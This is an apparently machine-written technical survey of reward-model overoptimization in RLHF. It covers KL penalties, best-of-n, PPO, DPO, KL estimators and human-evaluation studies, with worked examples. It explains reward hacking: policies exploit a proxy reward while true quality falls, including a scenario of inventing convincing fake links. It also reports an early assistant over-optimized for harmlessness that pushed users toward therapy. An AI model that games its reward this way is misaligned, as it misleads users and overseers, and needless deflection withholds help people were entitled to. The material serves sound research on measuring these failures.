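# KL budgets, proxy reward and true quality across alignment methods

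## Proxy reward, true quality and distance from a reference model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for tuning a language model so that people prefer its responses. Developers use it because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. They collect human comparisons between responses, train a second model to predict those comparisons, and then tune the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly. This score is a proxy for what people want. It agrees with human judgment on most ordinary text, but hard optimization tends to produce text on which the two disagree.

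In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tuned models to summarize Reddit posts, varied how strongly they optimized the reward model's score, and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse, and at the strongest levels the score was negatively correlated with human preferences. Researchers usually plot this rise and fall in quality against the KL divergence, which measures how far the tuned model has moved from its starting point.

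### From preference pairs to a reward model

A preference pair is a prompt x with two responses and a label showing which one a person preferred. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 such comparisons of summaries. The labels are noisy even with careful supervision. Their labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns these labels into scores. It assumes that each response y has a hidden score r(x, y), and that

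P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A one-point lead means that people prefer the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, and a two-point lead means 88%. Only differences between scores matter, so researchers set the zero point by convention. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shifts every score so that the untuned model averages zero.

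The standard method for fitting the scores starts with a language model and adds a small linear layer that outputs a single number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives a textbook description. Training minimizes −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the dataset, where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. The trained model is called a reward model, and its output is the proxy reward. True quality is what the proxy reward is meant to capture. Experimenters measure it with fresh human judgments or with a substitute, such as the score from a stronger, fixed reward model, which they call the gold reward.

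The response pairs used to train a reward model typically come from the language model before tuning. The reward model can therefore be accurate on the language model's usual output and quite wrong about responses the language model rarely produces.

### The KL penalty and its exact solution

Reinforcement learning has its own word for the thing being tuned. A policy, written π(y | x), gives the probability of each response to a prompt. The reference policy π₀ is the model before tuning, usually one that has already learned to imitate good demonstrations (supervised fine-tuning). The KL divergence between them is an average log ratio over responses from the tuned policy:

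KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x))], with y drawn from π.

Its unit is the nat, since the logarithm is natural, and for a real model it has to come from samples. It is zero when the two policies match. It grows when the tuned policy puts a lot of probability on responses that the reference policy almost never gives. The usual training objective subtracts it from the proxy reward:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀).

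The penalty strength λ (β in many papers) sets how much reward the policy loses for each nat of KL divergence from the reference model. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep its responses close to those the reward model saw in training.

This objective has an exact solution, which takes three lines to derive. Define a new distribution

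π_λ(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting it into the objective and collecting terms gives λ log Z(x) − λ · KL(π ‖ π_λ). The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π_λ, so π_λ is the unique best policy. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, prove the same result for any finite set of outputs and call π_λ an exponential tilt.

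A tilt multiplies the odds between two responses by exp(Δr/λ), where Δr is the difference in their rewards. When λ is very large, the probabilities barely change. As λ approaches zero, nearly all the probability moves to the highest-scoring response that the reference policy can produce. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to control theory in the 2000s, and notes that the fine-tuning literature largely rediscovered it.

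### Three ways of raising the proxy reward

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest proxy reward, without changing the model's weights. This procedure defines a probability distribution over responses, so it is also a policy, and its KL divergence from the reference grows with n.

Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. The model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the better ones more likely. The classic algorithm is PPO, from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). It computes the ratio of each choice's probability after the update to its probability before, and removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow band around one. PPO also trains a second network to predict the reward, so that the update can favor responses that beat the prediction. GRPO, from *DeepSeekMath*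 (2024), drops this network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average.

PPO's band limits the policy's distance from a recent version of itself, not from the reference. The KL penalty keeps the policy near the reference, though not every run has one. Lambert describes the penalty as standard in most RLHF as of 2026, but *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which uses a rule-based checker to grade mathematical answers, leaves it out, and Gao and colleagues set it to zero in most of their reinforcement learning experiments. A policy trained without the penalty still diverges from the reference by some number of nats. "KL budget" can mean either the divergence a policy is allowed to reach or the divergence it has reached.

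Direct alignment algorithms skip the separate reward model. The best known is DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived by solving the tilt formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = λ log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + λ log Z(x).

In the Bradley-Terry model only the difference between two rewards matters, so the awkward Z(x) term cancels. What remains is a loss that depends on the policy alone:

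−log σ(λ log(π(y_w | x)/π₀(y_w | x)) − λ log(π(y_l | x)/π₀(y_l | x))).

Minimizing this loss over the preference pairs trains the policy directly, with no sampling during training. The proxy reward is now implicit in the ratio between the trained and reference policies, and it can still be wrong. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that quality under these methods also rises and then falls as the KL budget grows.

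### The proxy frontier and the true-quality curve

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) formalizes alignment training as maximizing expected proxy reward within a KL budget of K nats. The proxy frontier is this maximum as a function of K. Exponential tilts trace out the frontier as λ varies, because each tilt maximizes the penalized objective, so no policy with the same KL can have a higher expected proxy reward.

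Real training can fall short of the frontier. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues tested this by training models to write positive movie reviews, with a sentiment classifier supplying the true reward. Across 22 training runs, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every KL, even when PPO trained on the classifier itself. In theory, both methods have the same optimum, so the difference must come from how closely each approaches it in practice.

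The true-quality curve plots true quality against the same KL. Each method has its own curve, whose points may come from different values of λ, different values of n, or successive checkpoints of one run. Overoptimization is the stretch of the curve where the proxy reward still rises but true quality falls. A gap between the two is not enough, since the proxy reward can overstate quality while quality is still improving. Lambert also distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimized model earns more proxy reward even on new prompts. The problem is that the proxy reward is an imperfect target. This is usually explained by Goodhart's law, in its popular wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

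### An example with three responses

A prompt with only three possible responses, which we can call plain, good and flashy, is enough to produce the whole pattern. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and their true values are 0, 1 and −1. The reward model scores the first two correctly but badly overrates the flashy response.

Before any tilt, the expected proxy reward is 0.09 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.11 and the expected true value is 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.08.

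When 1/λ is 1.2, the tilt multiplies the weight of the good response by e^1.2, about 3.32, and that of the flashy response by e^2.4, about 11.02. The three weights become 0.900, 0.299 and 0.110. Dividing them by their sum, Z = 1.309, gives probabilities of 0.688, 0.228 and 0.084. The proxy reward is 0.228 + 2 × 0.084, or about 0.40, and the true value is 0.228 − 0.084 = 0.144. For a tilt, the KL is the expected reward divided by λ, minus log Z, which here is 1.2 × 0.397 − 0.269, or about 0.21 nats. The same steps at other strengths give the following.

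| 1/λ | KL (nats) | Plain | Good | Flashy | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.11 | 0.080 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.837 | 0.138 | 0.025 | 0.19 | 0.113 |
| 1.2 | 0.21 | 0.688 | 0.228 | 0.084 | 0.40 | 0.144 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.426 | 0.315 | 0.259 | 0.83 | 0.056 |
| 3 | 2.49 | 0.133 | 0.268 | 0.598 | 1.46 | −0.330 |

The proxy reward rises with each row, while true value peaks at 1/λ ≈ 1.21, almost exactly the middle row, and then falls. The tuned policy is worse than the untuned one beyond about 0.79 nats. Beyond about 1.19 nats, the flashy response is more common than the good one and the average true value is negative.

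As 1/λ increases, the average of any quantity under the policy changes at a rate equal to that quantity's covariance with the proxy reward. For the proxy reward, this covariance is a variance, which cannot be negative, so the average proxy reward never falls. For true value, the covariance can change sign. It starts out positive because most of the probability is on the plain and good responses, which the proxy ranks correctly. Once the flashy response has gained enough probability, the covariance turns negative and average true value falls.

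When two differing responses are drawn from the reference policy, this proxy picks the better one 89% of the time, so checking it on that policy's samples would give little warning.

Dandapanthula and colleagues analyze a similar case in general form, with one good output and many bad ones that the base model produces with a small total probability ε. The true reward is 0 for the good output and −1 for each bad one. The proxy also gives the good output 0, but it gives each bad one a positive score γ, which is too high by 1 + γ. The proxy's average squared error on the base model's samples is only ε(1 + γ)², yet the bad outputs receive more than half the probability once 1/λ passes log((1 − ε)/ε)/γ. Rarity gives weak protection because this threshold depends on ε only logarithmically. Making the bad outputs ten times rarer raises it by only about 2.3/γ. In their model, true quality falls from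 the start because optimizing the proxy only moves probability from the good output to the bad ones. In the three-response example, true quality rises first because the proxy is partly right.

### The same KL, different quality

With n = 4, best-of-n on the same three responses returns plain, good and flashy with probabilities of 0.656, 0.304 and 0.039. Its KL, computed from the definition, is 0.22 nats, its proxy reward is 0.38 and its true value is 0.27. An exponential tilt with the same KL has a slightly higher proxy reward, 0.41, because the tilt maximizes proxy reward for a given KL, but its true value is only 0.14. Best-of-n also overoptimizes, but at a higher KL. Its true value peaks at 0.52 with n = 17, at about 1.51 nats, where the tilt's true value has already fallen to −0.07. This happens because best-of-n can never multiply a response's probability by more than n. At n = 4 it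 makes the flashy response about four times as likely, while the tilt with the same KL makes it more than eight times as likely. An example with three responses is far too small to predict the size of this gap in a real model, but it shows that KL alone need not determine true quality.

Gao and colleagues warned against using KL to compare the amount of optimization across methods. Some changes to a policy are unrelated to the reward and increase KL without affecting either the proxy or the gold score. Other changes add little KL but are targeted enough to alter behavior a great deal.

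Raising λ, stopping a run sooner or choosing a smaller n moves a policy along its method's curve of true quality against KL. Changing the method or the penalty may also just move the policy along that curve, or it may produce a different curve. Suppose methods A and B use the same reference policy and preference data, and Q_A(K) and Q_B(K) are the true quality each reaches at a KL of K nats. If the two curves coincide, the methods differ only in where they stop. Otherwise, the curves may differ in the height of the peak, the KL at which it occurs, or how steeply quality rises and falls on either side.

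## How the KL budget is measured

A language model can write too many possible responses to compute the KL exactly, so experimenters estimate it from samples. They generate a response to each of a set of prompts with the tuned policy, then compute the response's log probability under both the tuned policy and the reference policy. The difference between the two log probabilities is a noisy estimate of the KL, and the average of many such estimates is the value plotted on the horizontal axis. Lambert implements the calculation in a few lines of code in *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training.

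### Three estimators

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, described three formulas for a single reading. Write w for the reference policy's probability of the sampled response divided by the tuned policy's. Then

k1 = −log w

k2 = ½(log w)²

k3 = w − 1 − log w.

k1 is the plain log ratio. Its average is exactly the KL, so it is unbiased, but single readings are often negative even though the KL never is. k2 is never negative and usually varies less. Its average is a slightly different divergence, which is close to the KL only when the two policies are close. k3 adds w − 1 to k1. Under the tuned policy w averages one, so the addition leaves the average alone, and it cancels some of the noise because w is low wherever k1 is high. k3 is never negative either, since log w cannot exceed w − 1.

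The plain, good and flashy responses from the earlier example show the differences. The table uses the tilt with 1/λ = 1.2, whose true KL is 0.207 nats.

| Response | Reference probability | Tuned probability | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.900 | 0.688 | −0.27 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Good | 0.090 | 0.228 | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Flashy | 0.010 | 0.084 | 2.13 | 2.27 | 1.25 |
| Average under the tuned policy | | | 0.207 | 0.315 | 0.207 |
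| Standard deviation of one reading | | | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.34 |

More than two thirds of the readings from the k1 estimator are negative. The k2 estimator overstates the KL by 50%. The k3 estimator is correct on average and has less than half the spread of k1, so 100 readings of k3 are about as precise as 500 of k1.

Schulman ran the same comparison on pairs of normal distributions. At a true KL of 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the true KL for k1 and 1.42 times for k3, while k2 had a bias of only 0.2%. At a true KL of 0.5, the standard deviation was 2 times the true KL for k1 and 1.7 times for k3, and the bias of k2 had grown to 25%. The advantage of k3 over k1 had therefore already shrunk at 0.5, and overoptimization experiments often reach a KL of several nats.

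At that distance k3 can fail badly. Suppose the reference policy gives some response a probability of 0.1 and tuning has cut it to 0.00001. Then w is 10,000 and k3 is about 9,990. The response turns up on average once in 100,000 samples, yet it contributes about 0.1 nats to the expected value of k3. An experimenter with 1,000 samples will probably miss it and get an estimate about 0.1 nats too low. If it turns up once, the estimate will be about ten nats too high. In a k1 estimate from the same samples, that one appearance would lower the result by only 0.009 nats.

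*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) compares the k1 and k3 estimators on GPT-2, a small model, after tuning it with DPO to write positive film reviews. The KL was 6.76 nats. With one sampled response per prompt, k1 gave 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3 gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. The k3 estimates varied so much because of occasional negative reviews, which the untuned model wrote often and the tuned model almost never wrote.

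Amini and colleagues' own estimator uses the probabilities a language model computes for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), while k1 uses only those of the tokens actually sampled. At each position in a sampled response, they compute the exact KL between the two policies' next-token probabilities, then add up the results. The estimate is unbiased, cannot be negative, and provably has no more variance than k1. In the film-review test, its standard deviation was 0.11.

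### Tokens and whole responses

The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the response's log ratio is the sum of its tokens' log ratios. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, write the KL of a whole response as the expected sum of the KLs at each token.

Total KL depends heavily on answer length. A policy that averages 0.02 nats per token reaches 3 nats over 150 tokens and 6 nats over 300. If tuning makes the answers twice as long, the total doubles even when the average per token stays the same, so a plot of that average would not show the increase.

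KL is reported either per token or for the whole response. The KL term in GRPO, as written in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), is an average over the tokens of each response, so a training log can show 0.02 for a run whose whole-response KL is 6 nats. The budgets in Gao and colleagues' experiments are for whole responses, and so is the standard formula for best-of-n. A per-token figure has to be converted using the response lengths before it can be compared with them, and those lengths should be reported next to the KL anyway.

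### The estimator inside the penalty

The same formulas supply the KL penalty during training, but a formula that estimates the KL accurately can still produce the wrong update. Changing a model's weights changes the KL by altering both the log ratio of each response and how often each response appears. Tang and Munos point out that automatic differentiation, which computes the updates, treats the sampled responses as fixed and so captures only the change in the log ratios. For k1, that change averages to zero, so putting k1 directly into the loss adds noise without restraining the policy.

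Differentiating k3 restrains the policy, but for a single sampled choice it gives the gradient of KL(π₀ ‖ π), the divergence in the opposite direction, which leads to a different best policy. Differentiating k2 gives the correct gradient, even though k2 is a biased estimate of the KL. PPO-based RLHF uses the other correct method, which subtracts k1 from the reward and treats it as a constant when differentiating.

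Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested four of these set-ups by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. k1 in the loss made training unstable at several penalty strengths. k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every strength they tried, from 0.05 to 1. k3 in the loss, the version GRPO made popular, was stable. k1 in the reward was also stable and gave better models: at λ = 0.05, Qwen's average relative improvement was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions, which were outside the training task. These runs used a checker for the right answer instead of a learned reward model, so they are only indirect evidence about overoptimization.

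The ranking may not carry over to other algorithms. Yao and colleagues found that k1 in the reward made GRPO collapse on all three Qwen3 models they trained. They attribute this to GRPO rescaling rewards within each group of responses, which a KL term in the reward distorts. Shah and colleagues' main runs used a simpler baseline, the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports that only k2 gave stable training on whole sequences for diffusion language models, which do not write strictly from left to right.

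A per-token loss penalty also ignores how an early token affects the KL of later ones. Yao and colleagues add the later log ratios back into each token's update. On a 2024 high-school competition, this raised the larger model's chance of solving a problem within 16 attempts from 51% with the usual loss penalty to 64%, but lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's chance from 47% to 41%.

λ is therefore a poor measure of how far a policy has moved. Two runs with λ = 0.05 may have optimized different objectives, and even a correct gradient can be noisy. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with k1-style gradients and 18 with their exact per-token version, over the same range of λ. Of the models with the best trade-off between reward and KL, 76% came from the exact version. The horizontal axis of a reward-KL plot should show KL measured after training, whatever penalty was used.

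### Why many plots use the square root

Gao and colleagues plot their results against d = √KL because KL behaves like a squared distance when two policies are close. They credit this choice to 2022 work by Bai and colleagues. In Schulman's example with normal distributions, shifting the mean of a standard normal by 0.1 gives a KL of 0.005, and shifting it by 1 gives 0.5. Making the shift ten times larger therefore multiplies KL by 100 and √KL by 10.

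When Gao and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, KL also grew roughly with the square of the number of reinforcement learning steps, so √KL grew roughly in proportion to the steps. Proxy reward tends towards a straight line when plotted against √KL, which makes the bend in the gold reward easier to see.

On a square-root KL axis, the stretch from 1 to 4 nats is as wide as the stretch from 4 to 9. A decline at high KL therefore looks steeper than it would on a linear KL axis. Comparing the steepness of two published curves only makes sense if both use the same scale.

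### The KL of best-of-n

For best-of-n, a short argument gives the KL without any sampling. Rank every response the reference policy could write by proxy reward, and let u be a response's position in that ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, weighted by probability. One draw from the reference policy has a u spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has the largest of n such values, which falls below any level u with probability uⁿ. Its density is therefore n·uⁿ⁻¹, and since the reference density is 1, this is also the density ratio. The KL is the average of its logarithm:

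KL = log n + (n − 1) · E[log u].

For the largest of n even draws, the average of log u is −1/n, which gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

| n | KL (nats) |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 |

The formula does not include the reward model or the length of the responses. Once n is large, each doubling of n adds about 0.69 nats, so high budgets quickly require an impractical number of samples. Gao and colleagues drew 60,000 samples to reach 10 nats, and 20 nats would take about 1.3 billion.

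The argument assumes that the ranking is continuous, so that no response comes up twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is in general only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse output only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. As n grows, that probability approaches zero and the KL rises toward a limit of log 2, about 0.69 nats. The formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and keeps rising. It also overestimates the KL in the three-response example, giving 0.64 nats at n = 4 when the actual value is 0.22.

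The formula's error depends on how likely the model is to repeat itself. Beirami and colleagues show that if no response has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With δ at one in a billion and n = 1,000, that is 0.002 nats. Most long answers are far less likely than that, so the formula is accurate for them. It is poor for short factual answers, such as the reply to "What is the capital of France?" On prompts like this, with the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, it was already noticeably too high at n of about 20.

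Their replacement uses ε, the reference policy's probability of the response that best-of-n actually returned:

(1 − ε)ⁿ · [log n + (n − 1) log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + (1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ) · log[(1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ)/ε].

The new estimate reduces to the old formula when nε is tiny. When nε is large, it is close to log(1/ε), the KL of a policy that always returns that one response. For the two-output model at n = 4, the true KL is 0.46 nats, the new estimate is 0.50 and the old formula gives 0.64. Beirami and colleagues proved that the new estimate never exceeds the old formula. They only conjecture that its average never falls below the true KL, though tens of thousands of random numerical tests are consistent with this. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) note in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that Mroueh later derived similar bounds without assuming that every response has a different reward.

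Plots that use the formula can overstate the KL of best-of-n but never understate it, so a correction could only widen the gap that Gao and colleagues found, in which reinforcement learning uses more KL than best-of-n.

### Comparing methods on one axis

Even a perfect measurement of KL doesn't show what the policy's changes were for, as Gao and colleagues warn. Suppose the reference policy opens one answer in a hundred with "Certainly", and a tuned policy opens every answer that way, then continues as the reference policy would. The tuned policy's KL from the reference is log 100, or 4.6 nats, about the same as for best-of-n with n = 270, but readers would hardly notice a difference in quality.

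A serious change in behavior can also barely affect the average KL. For example, a policy might match the reference except on one prompt in a thousand, where it always gives a harmful answer that the reference would give once in a million tries. The KL is 13.8 nats on those prompts, but only 0.014 averaged over all prompts. A better estimator wouldn't reveal the change, because the true average is that small. An experimenter would have to check the KL on individual prompts or read the answers.

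A comparison between methods should at least measure KL the same way for each. All the policies need the same reference policy, since KL from the pretrained model and KL from the fine-tuned model have different zero points. They need the same prompts, because a policy can move a long way on coding questions and hardly at all on small talk. KL also has to be computed in the same direction, since the two directions give different values. For the tilt in the table above, KL(π ‖ π₀) is 0.21 nats and KL(π₀ ‖ π) is 0.14.

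Sampling temperature is easier to overlook. It controls how strongly a model favors its likeliest tokens, so changing it changes the policy. In the three-response example, sampling the untuned policy at a temperature of 0.5 moves it 0.07 nats from its own distribution at temperature 1. According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, k3 is unbiased only if the tokens came from the distribution whose probabilities go into it. If someone samples at 0.7 and scores at 1, the result estimates neither direction of KL. Samples from an outdated copy of the policy, common in large training runs, cause the same problem unless the experimenter reweights them.

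Finally, the policies should be compared at the same KL, which fixing λ does not ensure. Lambert describes a controller from the first work that applied RLHF to language models. It raises λ when the measured KL is above a target and lowers it when the KL is below, by at most 2% per update, so that runs with different random seeds end at the same KL. Developers have mostly gone back to a small fixed λ or to none. Instead of using a controller, experimenters can measure many checkpoints and compare the quality of each method at a common KL. Some 2026 training recipes, such as those for the Kimi models, have no reference policy. To measure the KL of such a run, experimenters have to pick a starting checkpoint afterwards and score the samples under it.

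## Held-out human judgments and their substitutes

Measuring true quality requires people to compare responses from every policy on the curve, whereas KL can be computed from log probabilities alone. Four studies published between 2020 and 2023 had people judge policies tuned to different degrees. Human preference rose and then fell in the work on summarization and instruction following. In the work on web search and dialogue, it had not fallen by the point where the experimenters stopped.

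### Where people saw quality fall

Stiennon and colleagues saw labelers' preferences rise and then fall across PPO policies trained against a single 1.3-billion-parameter reward model at a range of penalty strengths λ. For three policies trained against that model, KL was 3.8 nats at λ = 0.10, 9.4 at 0.07 and 19 at 0.05, so halving λ multiplied KL by five.

"Learning to summarize from human feedback" includes sample summaries from an overoptimized policy whose KL divergence from the reference policy was 250 nats. If the policy kept to the task's limit of under 48 tokens, the divergence averaged more than 5 nats per token, which means it typically chose tokens that the reference policy would choose less than once in 150 tries. The summaries were long, odd and poor, but they still gave the gist of the post.

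Quality held up well at much shorter distances. The final 1.3-billion-parameter policy, trained against a later reward model, was 18 nats from its reference, and labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Quality may still have peaked before 18 nats. The labelers read summaries sampled at temperature zero, which changes the policy, so the 18-nat figure only roughly describes the distance of the text they saw.

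The training data for the later reward model gives an idea of the label counts. It includes 981 comparisons of human-written summaries with the policy at 3.8 nats, 215 at 9.4 nats and 208 at 19 nats. A win rate based on 210 judgments has a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a collapse but too large to locate a peak.

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, found the same rise and fall in general instruction following. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a small open model, on 10,000 demonstrations and collected human preferences on 10,000 pairs of its answers. They then trained a reward model on these preferences and optimized against it with PPO, best-of-n and expert iteration, which fine-tunes a model on the winners of best-of-n. Crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test compared each policy's answers to 805 instructions with answers from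 Davinci003, an OpenAI model.

The fine-tuned model won 44% of these comparisons. The best PPO policy won 55% and best-of-16 won 51%, but win rates fell with further optimization. PPO usually peaked very early in a run of 390 steps. Dubois and colleagues plotted win rate against proxy reward, not KL, so their plots don't show how many nats of KL each peak corresponds to. For best-of-n, however, the standard formula gives 1.8 nats at n = 16.

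### Where no fall appeared

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to search the web and write answers with references. They first trained it to imitate human demonstrations, then optimized against a reward model using best-of-n or PPO. They collected about 21,500 human comparisons and kept 5,500 of them for evaluation. People preferred the best-of-64 answers to the imitation model's answers 68% of the time, at a distance of 3.2 nats from the reference policy by the best-of-n formula. They preferred the PPO policy's answers only 58% of the time, at about 12 nats, even though the researchers had used human evaluations to compare a couple of KL budgets before choosing this one.

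PPO therefore used nearly four times as much KL as best-of-64 for less than half the lead. Some of the difference is unrelated to KL, because best-of-64 makes 64 attempts at browsing an unpredictable web and can keep the one that found the best pages. Nakano and colleagues also point out that their reward model was trained mainly on outputs from imitation and best-of-n policies, which may have made it easier for PPO to exploit.

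*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) tested best-of-n on a 52-billion-parameter dialogue model. Crowdworkers' ratings rose with each increase in n, from 1 to 4, 16 and 64. Bai and colleagues put the KL divergence at n = 64 at 4.2 nats, which is log n alone. The full formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, gives 3.2.

They also had crowdworkers rate snapshots of the policy taken during reinforcement learning. At every turn of a conversation, two snapshots replied and the worker chose the better reply. They converted the wins into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Helpfulness improved a good deal during training, but by less than the preference model (their name for a reward model) had predicted. The KL penalty coefficient λ was 0.001 and KL typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty typically reduced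 the reward by less than 0.1 points and probably did little to restrain the policy.

Overoptimization explains at most part of that shortfall. The prediction was based on single replies to held-out prompts, while the crowdworkers' judgments came from whole conversations that the snapshots had partly written. When Bai and colleagues scored those conversations with the same preference model, a significant part of the gap closed. Comparing proxy reward with human judgment requires using the same prompts for both, as does comparing two KLs.

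| Study | Method | Distance reached | Human preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | PPO | Up to 250 nats in printed samples | Rose, then fell |
| Dubois and colleagues | PPO, best-of-n, expert iteration | Plotted against proxy reward | Rose, then fell |
| Nakano and colleagues | Best-of-n | 3.2 nats | 68% at n = 64, no fall reported |
| Nakano and colleagues | PPO | About 12 nats | 58% at the chosen stopping point |
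| Bai and colleagues | Best-of-n | 3.2 nats | Still rising at n = 64 |
| Bai and colleagues | PPO | Typically under 100 nats | Rose, but less than predicted |

Stiennon and colleagues took best-of-n further, to n = 2,048 (6.6 nats), using their reward models and ROUGE, an older metric that counts words shared with a human-written summary. Human preference peaked sooner with ROUGE, and at a much lower level. The KL distance at which quality starts to fall therefore depends heavily on the proxy.

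They also mention, without showing the data, that labelers rated best-of-n and PPO policies with the same average proxy reward as similar in quality, although the PPO policy had the larger KL. If this holds generally, the two methods follow the same curve when quality is plotted against proxy reward but different curves when it is plotted against KL. This is the most direct human evidence in these studies that two methods can reach different quality at the same KL, and it deserves a proper replication.

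### What people reward

Human judgments are also measurements with their own errors. The annotators in Dubois and colleagues' study preferred the longer answer 62% of the time and answers containing lists 69% of the time. Best-of-16 increased the average answer length from 278 characters to 570. Some of the extra length was presumably useful, but a win rate doesn't show how much was padding.

Researchers can correct human judgments for the effect of length after collecting them. Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts the winner of each comparison from the two policies' identities and the ratio of the summaries' lengths, then used it to estimate win rates at equal length. This lowered their tuned models' win rate against human-written summaries by about five percentage points, leaving the larger model at about 65%.

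Factual errors are harder to adjust for. Bai and colleagues did not expect their crowdworkers to check facts, and the workers often preferred responses with web links that did not work. The workers agreed with the researchers only about 63% of the time. If a policy learned to invent convincing links, its measured quality would keep rising on a curve drawn from such labels.

A single preference score can also combine qualities that peak at different points in optimization. At an earlier stage of the same project, many policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that these policies were over-optimized for harmlessness and under-optimized for helpfulness. Optimizing such a policy further would improve one quality and damage the other.

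### Held-out preference models

Because human labels are slow and expensive to collect, Bai and colleagues also tried a substitute that needs no new labels. They split their comparisons in half and trained a separate preference model on each half. They ran reinforcement learning against the "train" model and scored the policy with the "test" model, using seven sizes of policy and seven sizes of test model. The two models' scores agreed closely early in training. In the run Bai and colleagues highlight, the scores diverged after about 150,000 training samples, with the test model giving the lower score. Larger preference models were more robust than small ones.

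The test detects errors that depend on which comparisons a model was trained on. If a few mislabeled pairs led the train model to overrate a certain phrase, the test model probably did not learn the same error, and its score will stop rising when the policy starts using the phrase. The test cannot detect an error that both models learn from their data. The two halves of the data have the same labelers, the same kinds of prompts, and responses from the same language models, so a bias toward length or confident falsehoods will appear in both. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the experiments inconclusive because the two models may fail in correlated ways.

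The three-response example from earlier shows how much an error shared by the proxy and a held-out model can matter. The flashy response has a true value of −1, and the proxy scores it 2. Suppose a held-out model has half the proxy's error, so it scores the flashy response 0.5, and it scores the other two responses correctly. True value peaks at 0.21 nats, but the held-out score keeps rising until about 2.9 nats. By then the policy gives the flashy response 69% of the time, and average true value has fallen to −0.46. Stopping training at the held-out peak would therefore produce a policy far worse than the untuned one.

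Nakano and colleagues checked their held-out model against human labels and found that its scores predicted human preference well for best-of-n. They limit that finding to policies that had not been optimized against a reward model with reinforcement learning. Their PPO policy had moved much further from the reference than best-of-64 had, and passing a test on best-of-n at 3 nats does not establish that a held-out model is reliable on PPO at 12 nats.

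### Gold reward models

Experimenters can remove the ambiguity by defining true quality as the score of a gold reward model. The gold model usually also labels the pairs that train the proxy, so they know exactly what the proxy was meant to learn. They can then vary the amount of data or the size of the proxy and measure the effect as often as they like. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* took this approach, and its curves are fitted to gold reward.

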